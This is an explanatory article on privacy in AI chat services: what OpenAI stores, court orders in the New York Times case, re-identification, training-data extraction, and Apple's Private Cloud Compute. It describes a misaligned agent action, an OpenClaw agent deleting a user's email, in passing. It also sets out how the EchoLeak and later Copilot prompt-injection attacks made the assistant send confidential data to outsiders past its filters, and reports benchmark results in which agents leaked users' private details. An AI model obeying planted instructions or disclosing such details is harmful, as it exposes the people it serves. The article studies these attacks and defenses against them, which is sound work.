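A conversation with an assistant can be hard to take back. If a user uploads her blood test results to ChatGPT and asks whether her thyroid medicine could be making her tired, OpenAI keeps the conversation after she closes the app and may use it to train later models. In 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep even the chats that users deleted, then ordered it to give news publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Share buttons and software faults have exposed other conversations.

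### What OpenAI keeps

According to its *US privacy policy* (updated September 10, 2026), OpenAI collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from any services the user connects. With the librarian's question, it also receives her IP address, general location, device type and the time. If she is on a plan with ads (Free or Go), OpenAI records what kinds of ads she looks at, and advertisers may tell it what she has bought from them.

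The chat stays in her account until she deletes it. It then disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. But OpenAI can keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and deleting the chat doesn't delete a copy that the company has already de-identified (stripped of details that identify the user) and separated from her account. Her test results may also remain, because deleting a chat does not delete a file that ChatGPT has saved separately in her library.

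OpenAI may train its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. The opt-out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If the librarian asks her question, opts out the next day and deletes the chat a week later, a de-identified copy may already be in the training data. To be sure of keeping the question out, she has to opt out before asking it.

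She could also use a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in her history. OpenAI does not train on these chats but, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*, may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If she saves the chat, the ordinary rules and her training setting apply.

Several other groups may see the conversation. OpenAI's policy allows it to pass data to companies that provide hosting, customer service and safety checks, and to the authorities when the law requires it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI and Google both mentioned human reviewers who read chats to help improve models. Both companies advised users not to enter personal information they wouldn't want others to see, but that advice is hard to follow when asking about one's own health.

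OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts by default, but the account's administrators may be able to read them. If the librarian uses her employer's account, her employer may therefore see her question. The table compares the two kinds of ChatGPT account with personal Claude and Gemini accounts. For Claude and Gemini, it gives the 2025 rules that King and colleagues reported.

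| | ChatGPT, personal | ChatGPT, business | Claude, personal (2025) | Gemini, personal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | No | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes |
| Usual storage time | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same, unless the organization sets its own limit | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36 |
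| Main thing to watch | De-identified copies survive deletion | Administrators may read chats | Opting out of training also shortens storage | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for 3 years |

### Six companies' privacy policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They sorted the companies' statements by hand, using categories based largely on California's privacy law, and a second researcher reviewed each person's work. They decided against using a language model for this because it might hallucinate.

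All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI set no general time limit for keeping chats. The other three set limits, but every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

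Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data but doesn't list what it removes. Even thorough removal would leave a lot of personal information in the chats, because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot in more detail than they do on a form. In an example from the study, a chat may reveal that someone has HIV and how they got it.

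The study examines what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Where a company wrote that it "may" train on something, King and colleagues assumed that it does, which could overstate the practice. They are also inconsistent about Google. Their summary table says it offers a way to opt out of training, but their text says that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear one. OpenAI had spread its rules over at least six documents, and if privacy researchers have trouble finding clear answers in the companies' documents, ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

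### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build their models. Other news publishers later brought similar cases. The Times also alleged that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles word for word. The best evidence of how often this happened was in users' chats, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

In January 2025, the publishers raised the deletions with Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes about evidence in the case. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that this would go against users' requests and many privacy laws. By May, it still had not said whether it would save those chats without a court order. On May 13, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all chat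 logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

For the next four months, pressing "delete" removed a chat from the user's account but not from OpenAI's systems. Temporary chats also stayed on those systems. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes one user's angry post about this, which drew more than a million views. The order did not give OpenAI any new permission to train its models, and OpenAI told users in *Response to NYT data demands* that their training settings still applied.

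OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep some of the chats it had already saved. The company now says this restored users' control over their chats. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers argue that evidence was lost, alleging that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and that some deletions continued after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

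Both complaints have some merit. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely than others to delete the chat, the remaining logs would understate the copying. But the librarian had no part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI had told her that her chat would be deleted within 30 days. The policy does include an exception for legal obligations, but few people would expect it to cover every deleted chat at once.

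### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to study the chats OpenAI had kept. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million and eventually agreed to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. It therefore did not include chats written and deleted in the summer of 2025.

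OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles, but the publishers wanted all 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ruled for the publishers. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

OpenAI relied on two earlier cases. In one, an appeals court had stopped the US financial regulator from getting thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. In the other, users suing the weight-loss app Noom wanted the chat logs of 2,500 users. A judge made them use search terms to find the relevant chats, because they did not need the chats of users who had not complained. OpenAI noted that Wang's order covered 8,000 times as many private conversations.

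The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would expose their lawyers' strategy. They also thought the privacy risk was small. Brittain's *OpenAI Fights Order to Turn Over 20 Million Chats* quotes a Times spokesperson as saying, "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk," because OpenAI would anonymize the chats and a protective order would limit their use. Wang had also cited a case in which Anthropic produced five million records of prompts and answers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered them, so that court never had to weigh users' privacy.

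District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this lenient test, Stein could have let the order stand even if he preferred OpenAI's proposal. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he distinguished the wiretap case because its recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them.

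Stein also reasoned that chats that copy nothing could still be relevant, because they might help OpenAI show that its use of the articles was fair. That is a good reason to find out what the other 99.99% of conversations were about, but a weaker one for letting the publishers' lawyers read them, since a neutral expert could have sorted the chats by topic and reported the totals. People who voluntarily share something for one purpose, as the librarian did when she gave OpenAI her test results to get an answer about her medicine, may also not have agreed to its use for another.

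OpenAI complied with the order. According to its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), it also had to give the sample to the authors who were suing it. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the company masked personal details and set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The parties still had to discuss privacy protections for them.

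In the July 2026 motion, the publishers ask the court to sanction OpenAI. The company had told the court in May 2025 that it could not search large sets of chat logs for particular content without building a custom system. The publishers say that OpenAI's own witness contradicted this under oath in April 2026, and that the company had already searched for their material. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If the claim is true, OpenAI might have been able to find the relevant chats much earlier, and there would have been less reason to hand over millions of irrelevant ones.

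The publishers also complain that OpenAI removed so much from the sample that it became "unusable", and ask the judge to bar the company from relying on it. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will have handed over 20 million private conversations that it cannot rely on and that the publishers consider unusable. OpenAI accuses the Times of continuing to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*.

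As of early November 2026, the court had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Why a chat without a name can identify someone

Software can find and remove names, email addresses and phone numbers fairly easily. Other identifying details are harder to remove, because each may be harmless alone but identify a person when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches, and OpenAI cited the episode against the newspaper in its objection.

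An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the librarian's town has 20,000 residents and one in a thousand, or 20 people, works in a library. If one in seven residents is in her fifties, about three of the 20 remain. If one in ten of those takes thyroid medicine, the expected number of matches is 0.3, so a chat that mentions all four facts probably fits only her. She might well mention them all, because an assistant gives better advice when it knows her age, her medicine and her job.

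Removing the town would help a lot, since many people in the country share the other three details. But the software would have to recognize every sentence that reveals the town, such as a complaint about a local bridge, or the chat would still identify her. If it removes too much, the chat loses its value as evidence, which is roughly what the publishers say happened to the sample.

AOL put its data on the open internet, whereas the ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts who face penalties for misusing them. The risk to any one person is therefore much smaller, but it is not zero, and the Times spokesperson was wrong to say it was. The sample also contained only a fraction of all chats. OpenAI says it stores "billions" of conversations. If the number were 10 billion, each would have a 1-in-500 chance of selection, and someone with 1,000 conversations would have about two in the sample.

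OpenAI's own privacy argument has a weakness too. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger objects that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with, or keep it longer than it needed. A court can't order a company to hand over chats that no longer exist. Some storage is useful, of course, since people go back to old conversations, but OpenAI could delete old chats automatically unless users chose to keep them. (Apple's Private Cloud Compute goes further and aims to keep nothing after each request.)

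### Shared links, bugs and pasted secrets

Many people have published their own chats by accident. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 it also offered a checkbox that made the shared chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. Some of the chats in search results that summer were very personal. King and colleagues note that OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash, and that Amazon's Nova also made shared chats available to search engines, though without the user's name.

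Other companies gave users even less warning. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Pressing Grok's share button put a chat on a public page, with no separate checkbox. Two months earlier, users of Meta's AI app had posted medical and legal questions to its public "Discover" feed, some apparently without realizing that strangers could read them.

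In all these cases the software worked as its designers intended, but users had to guess whether "share" meant sending a link to one friend or publishing a page for everyone. A company can largely prevent accidental exposure by keeping shared pages out of search engines and showing people exactly who can read them. Removing a page later is less effective, since someone may already have copied it.

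A software fault can expose users who have made no mistake. On March 20, 2023, a bug in an open-source program that ChatGPT relied on showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline. A title alone can reveal private information, as "Thyroid medicine and fatigue" would about the librarian. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including their names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers.

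Data can also leak from a supplier. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a firm that analyzed how people used the website for OpenAI's API. The data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, because Mixpanel had never received them. OpenAI stopped using the firm. Limiting the data each supplier receives reduces the damage from such a breach.

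In the best-known workplace case, employees gave ChatGPT confidential data themselves, without any bug or attack. In the spring of 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung employees had pasted confidential source code and a meeting transcript into ChatGPT, soon after the company allowed its chip division to use it. Samsung then banned such tools on its devices. There was no evidence that outsiders had seen the material, but Samsung no longer controlled where it was stored or whether OpenAI would train on it. A business account with training turned off would have solved part of this problem. A ban only works if employees don't use the tools on their own phones instead.

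### What a model can memorize

Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A language model doesn't store its training text as files, but it can sometimes reproduce parts of it exactly. If a passage appears many times in the training text, the model may learn to predict each of its tokens with near certainty, and it will then write out the whole passage when given the beginning.

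The probability of an exact copy depends heavily on that certainty. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token the figure is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. (This is the same formula as for an agent that has to get every step of a task right.)

In the 2021 paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can reproduce private details from its training text. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked copied, and found that 604 were copies of training text. One gave a person's name, address and phone number. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document.

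In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract training text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as an assistant rather than to continue web pages. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions it sometimes began to recite training text, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

The Times' complaint about recited articles concerns the same phenomenon. In 2024 OpenAI called such recitation "a rare bug". Models memorize news articles especially easily because many websites copy them, whereas the librarian's question probably appears only once. If OpenAI also removes her name before training, a later model is unlikely to repeat her chat in a form that identifies her. The risk is higher for text that people paste repeatedly, such as an email signature with a home address.

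Outsiders can't easily measure the risk that a model will reveal users' chats. Nasr and colleagues could search a large collection of web pages to confirm that a model had memorized a passage, but nobody outside OpenAI has a collection of users' conversations to search. If ChatGPT produced what looked like a stranger's medical history, a researcher would have trouble telling whether it was real or invented. OpenAI could run this test itself and publish the results.

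Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data, and can use filters to block some of the text that models still memorize. Anthropic also trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training text, according to King and colleagues. This makes accidental leaks less likely, but the "poem" trick showed that such training can fail when someone tries to defeat it.

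### Regulators in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. King and colleagues report that the FTC had made three companies delete the personal data they had improperly used for training and the algorithms they had built with it. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

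In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law. Unlike the Stanford researchers, who had only the published policies, the FTC can use subpoenas to get internal records, which would show whether the companies store and delete chats as they tell users they do.

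European law is stricter because it requires a company to have a legal basis for any use of personal data, including training. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, shortly after the bug that exposed chat titles. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and partly for failing to report the bug to it. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

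The same month, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. The developer has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract the data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on public posts by adult users in Europe. That decision offers little guidance on private chats, since people who post publicly expect strangers to read their posts.

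In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about comments that a European banking authority had passed to the consulting firm Deloitte with code numbers in place of names. It held that such data can be personal for the organization that holds the key to the codes, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the writers. By that test, the librarian's chat would still be personal data without her name if the person reading it could identify her from her town, her job and her medicine.

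## EchoLeak and assistants that pass on private data

An assistant can send private data to the wrong person even if the provider stores that data carefully. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. An outsider could have made Copilot give away confidential data by sending an employee one email. Assistants can also reveal private details when nobody is attacking them, for example by telling a manager about a medical appointment.

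### One email from outside

Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's emails and files and adding relevant passages to the model's input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider sent the employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search could bring up this email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and included confidential details in its reply, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the outsider's server while displaying the reply.

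This is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an assistant reads and the assistant treats that text as instructions. Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything. An earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, required the user to click a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

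EchoLeak got past three safeguards Microsoft had against this kind of attack. One filter looked for planted instructions, another removed outside links from replies, and a list of approved sites limited what the employee's software could contact.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11 under the number CVE-2025-32711. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft gave the higher score because it judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and allow some tampering with data.

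There is no evidence of real victims. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited and says users don't need to take any action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind because it worked on a product in use, not because anyone is known to have stolen data with it. A lack of complaints proves little, since a victim would have seen at most a broken image or link. Microsoft's advisory is better evidence because the company runs the service, but outsiders can't check its records.

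### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: the assistant can access private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

Copilot met all three conditions. It could read the employee's files, it read mail from strangers, and its replies could cause the employee's software to contact an outside server. If any one had been missing, the attack would have failed. Many useful personal assistants also meet all three, because anyone can write to an inbox, and an assistant that answers mail has to be able to send it.

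### Why the problem persists

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone typed a command into a field meant for a name and the database executed it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation, because the user's request and the stranger's email reach it as parts of one long text. An app can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to heed them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary inside the prompt. The agency warns that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should focus on limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity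 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Later flaws in Copilot support this warning. The team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, found three more zero-click flaws, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described on December 3, 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each flaw let data out by a different route: images in replies, documents that Copilot created, and code that it ran. Microsoft fixed the last flaw on November 15, about three months after Cato reported it. Cato knows of no affected customers.

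Other researchers found two more leaks in Copilot in 2026. SearchLeak needed one click (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). CoSnitch relied partly on corrupting what Copilot remembers between conversations (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

Criminals are also trying prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Researchers at Google and Forcepoint found planted instructions on public web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These findings don't show how often such attacks succeed.

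### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to give instructions in an email less weight than instructions from the user. This causes no delay and needs no approval from the user, but it only reduces the chance that the model will follow the email's instructions. A small company that rents its model from a provider may also be unable to retrain it.

A filter is separate software, often another model, that examines text before the assistant reads or acts on it. Filters are easier to add, but they can miss attacks and block harmless work. *CAITLYN* (2026) compared several defenses on two tests that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The table shows the results for one agent. With no added defense, the agent's only protection was whatever resistance its model had learned in training.

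| Defense | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | False alarms on harmless tasks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, SafeClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marking outside text as data | 13.6% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Specialized detector | 3.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |

The specialized detector stopped most of the attacks in AgentDojo, but someone who gave the agent 20 harmless chores a day would get about 12 false alarms. With the judge, AgentDojo had no successful attacks and no false alarms, but on SafeClawBench the judge prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without it. A filter's good result on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

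Real attackers can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defenses, including filters and training methods. The attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Newer tests take this into account. In *AutoDojo* (2026), for example, a language model revises each attack over six rounds.

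### Designs that remove a condition

A stricter approach makes the leak impossible even if the model obeys the attacker. An app can keep outside mail away from an assistant that reads confidential files. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly added an option of this kind after EchoLeak. But the assistant then can't use a customer's email to answer a question about that customer's order.

The app can instead withhold the private data by letting the assistant read only the inbox. This protects the files, though the inbox itself may contain bank statements and test results. The third option is to block every way of sending data out, which suits an assistant that only summarizes, but developers have to find every route. EchoLeak reached the attacker's server through an approved Microsoft service, and ReLeak used features that looked unrelated to sending data. Narrow permissions and confirmation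 prompts, which would have helped in the Replit and OpenClaw cases, can also limit what an injected instruction does.

CaMeL, a design from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), lets an assistant keep more of its abilities by separating planning from reading. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob the address in the landlord's email, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Bob. A second model reads the email but has no tools, so it can only return an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies security rules to that data before every tool call.

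An instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements can't add a step to the program. The email can still cause the second model to return a false address, so CaMeL protects the user's data better than it protects the accuracy of the message. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

*CapLite* (2026) compares five such designs on 15 models. It introduces one of them, also called CapLite, for agents built on small models. In three of the others (DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent), the agent's own model helps write the security rules or plans.

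| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | about 27% | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. The two strictest designs were the safest but completed the fewest tasks, and Progent, which completed the most, let through the most attacks. An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task, more than CapLite, so security did not always require more computing. All five designs had low completion rates, probably because small models struggle with many of the tasks anyway.

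Simple rules can work well when developers know what they need to protect. *LivePI* (2026) tested a defense for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. With seven custom rules, such as one that blocked access to a cryptocurrency wallet's passwords, no attack in the test succeeded, and the agent lost little usefulness on 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers wrote the rules for resources they knew were at risk. A household would need someone to write rules for its own accounts, and those rules wouldn't protect an account that person forgot.

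Tasks are hardest to protect when the right action depends on text from someone other than the user. If a school emails parents a list of forms to complete, a parent may want the assistant to do exactly what the email says. A design that never lets outside text determine the assistant's actions will block this request along with the attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defenses and finds that most cannot support such tasks and that 33 need extra computing.

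### The wrong detail to the wrong person

An assistant can reveal too much even without an attacker. Suppose the librarian from the last section asks her assistant to arrange a meeting with her manager. The manager suggests Tuesday at 2:00, but her calendar shows an appointment at a thyroid clinic then. The assistant replies that she can't come because she will be at the clinic. The answer is true and helps to schedule the meeting, but she did not want her manager to know about the appointment.

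The assistant could not have avoided this by treating the appointment as a secret from everyone. If her sister is driving her to the clinic, the sister needs the address and the time. The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, accounts for the difference. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) sets out the parts that specify those norms:

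- the type of information, here a medical appointment
- the person it is about, the librarian
- the sender, the assistant writing on her behalf
- the recipient, her manager or her sister
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information may be passed on, such as in confidence or only as far as the task requires

Changing the recipient or the information can change whether sharing is appropriate. The assistant can tell the sister about the appointment, but it should tell the manager only that the librarian is busy. Ordinary access controls decide who can open a file, but the assistant already has legitimate access to the calendar and has to judge what it may repeat in each message.

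The theory works best where people agree on the norms. But some managers and employees talk freely about their health, and few customs exist yet for assistants that write on someone's behalf. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study by Tran and colleagues in which 300 ChatGPT users judged what was appropriate more by safeguards such as anonymization than by how trustworthy the recipient was. An assistant that is unsure could ask the user before it mentions the clinic, though that would mean another interruption.

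### Testing what assistants disclose

Researchers test this judgment by giving an assistant more information than it should pass on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the open shopping list also contains personal items. The test scores both whether the agent includes what the colleague needs and whether it leaves out what the colleague should not see, since an agent could avoid every leak by sending nothing.

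CIMemories, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, examines assistants that remember earlier conversations. The assistant's memory holds more than 100 personal details about each invented user, and its tasks include applying for a loan and writing to a landlord. Labels show which details are appropriate to share for each task. Some leading models inappropriately revealed up to 69% of the details, and models that revealed fewer details often did worse at the tasks.

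GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. The model revealed different details in response to identical prompts. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

The result may differ in a conversation, where the other person can keep asking. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had one language model hold private information while another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

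Models leak much less private data when they reason about each disclosure first. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes PrivacyChecker, a method that has the model identify who would be sending what to whom, and judge whether that is appropriate, before it writes a message. This cut the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1, while the messages remained about as helpful. The test deliberately uses situations with something to leak, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. But 8% is still high for medical information, because a disclosure can't be undone.

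Training can also teach models the same habit. Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on about 700 invented examples, rewarding models for completing a task without revealing unsuitable details. The models leaked substantially fewer of these details and stayed about as useful, and the improvement carried over to a separate test.

But later training for another purpose can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training) on harmless data can make models worse at judging what to share. A model fine-tuned to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who adapts a model for scheduling therefore needs to repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if the new training data contains nothing private.

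A scheduling app can avoid much of the problem by giving the assistant only the times when the user is free or busy. The assistant then can't reveal the clinic to the manager, because it doesn't have that information. But it also can't work out that the librarian would rather move a haircut than a medical appointment, so she would have to make that choice herself.

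## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a design meant to keep requests from the provider

Withholding calendar details from an assistant protects the librarian only when the assistant doesn't need them. When it needs her data, the company that runs the model can normally read it too. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to try to prevent this. The system's servers handle requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple designed them so that even its own staff can't read or keep those requests. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers.

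### Why end-to-end encryption does not work here

Apple's iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, and Apple's servers pass on scrambled text. This approach can't work for a language model, which needs readable text. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for private AI services on standard hardware, points out that an ordinary provider controls both the hardware and the software, so it can read everything. A privacy policy restricts how the provider may use the text but doesn't make other uses technically impossible.

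Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute in the post that introduced it. The table pairs each requirement with a failure it is meant to prevent.

| Requirement | Meaning | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use the data only to answer the request, then delete it | Copies survive in logs or debugging files |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just policies | Network equipment records thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault |
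| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way into a running server | An administrator copies user data during an emergency backup |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one person's requests | Breaking into one server gives access to any chosen user's data |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | A company shows researchers one program and runs another |

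To meet these requirements, Apple left out tools engineers normally rely on. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose log, and only statistics Apple has approved in advance can leave them. This protects users but probably makes faults harder to fix. If an assistant leaves items off a shopping list, an ordinary provider can look up the conversation, but Apple would need the user to report the problem or would have to reproduce it.

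### One request from start to finish

Suppose the librarian opens a long email from her clinic and taps "Summarize". This feature used Apple's servers in the 2025 version of macOS that Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Their analysis and Apple's post describe these steps:

1. Her device already holds single-use tokens, which show that it may use the service. Apple issues them with a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Apple can later recognize its signature but can't tell which device it signed for.
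2. The device asks for available servers, called nodes. A load balancer, which spreads work among the nodes, offers a small group of them.
3. Each node provides an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. It includes a digital fingerprint of the code, and any change to the code changes the fingerprint. The device looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved releases. Apple can add releases to the log, but outsiders would notice if it removed one.
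4. If the fingerprint is in the log, the device encrypts the email so that only those nodes can read it.
5. The encrypted email goes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
6. A node decrypts the email, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data.

If a fault leaves data on the node's disk, the next restart makes it unreadable, because the node generates a new random encryption key each time and doesn't save the old one.

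| Party | Can see | Should not be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | That her device may use the system | Her requests |
| Relay company | Her network address | The email |
| Load balancer and gateway | Which model the request needs, and a valid token | Her identity, her network address or the email |
| Node | The whole email | Her network address |
| Apple's staff | Approved statistics | The email |

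The relay company can see where a request came from and the node has access to its contents, so the system also depends on Apple and the relay company not combining their records. Hiding the IP address doesn't make the email anonymous either, because a clinic's email usually contains the patient's name and the node has to process it.

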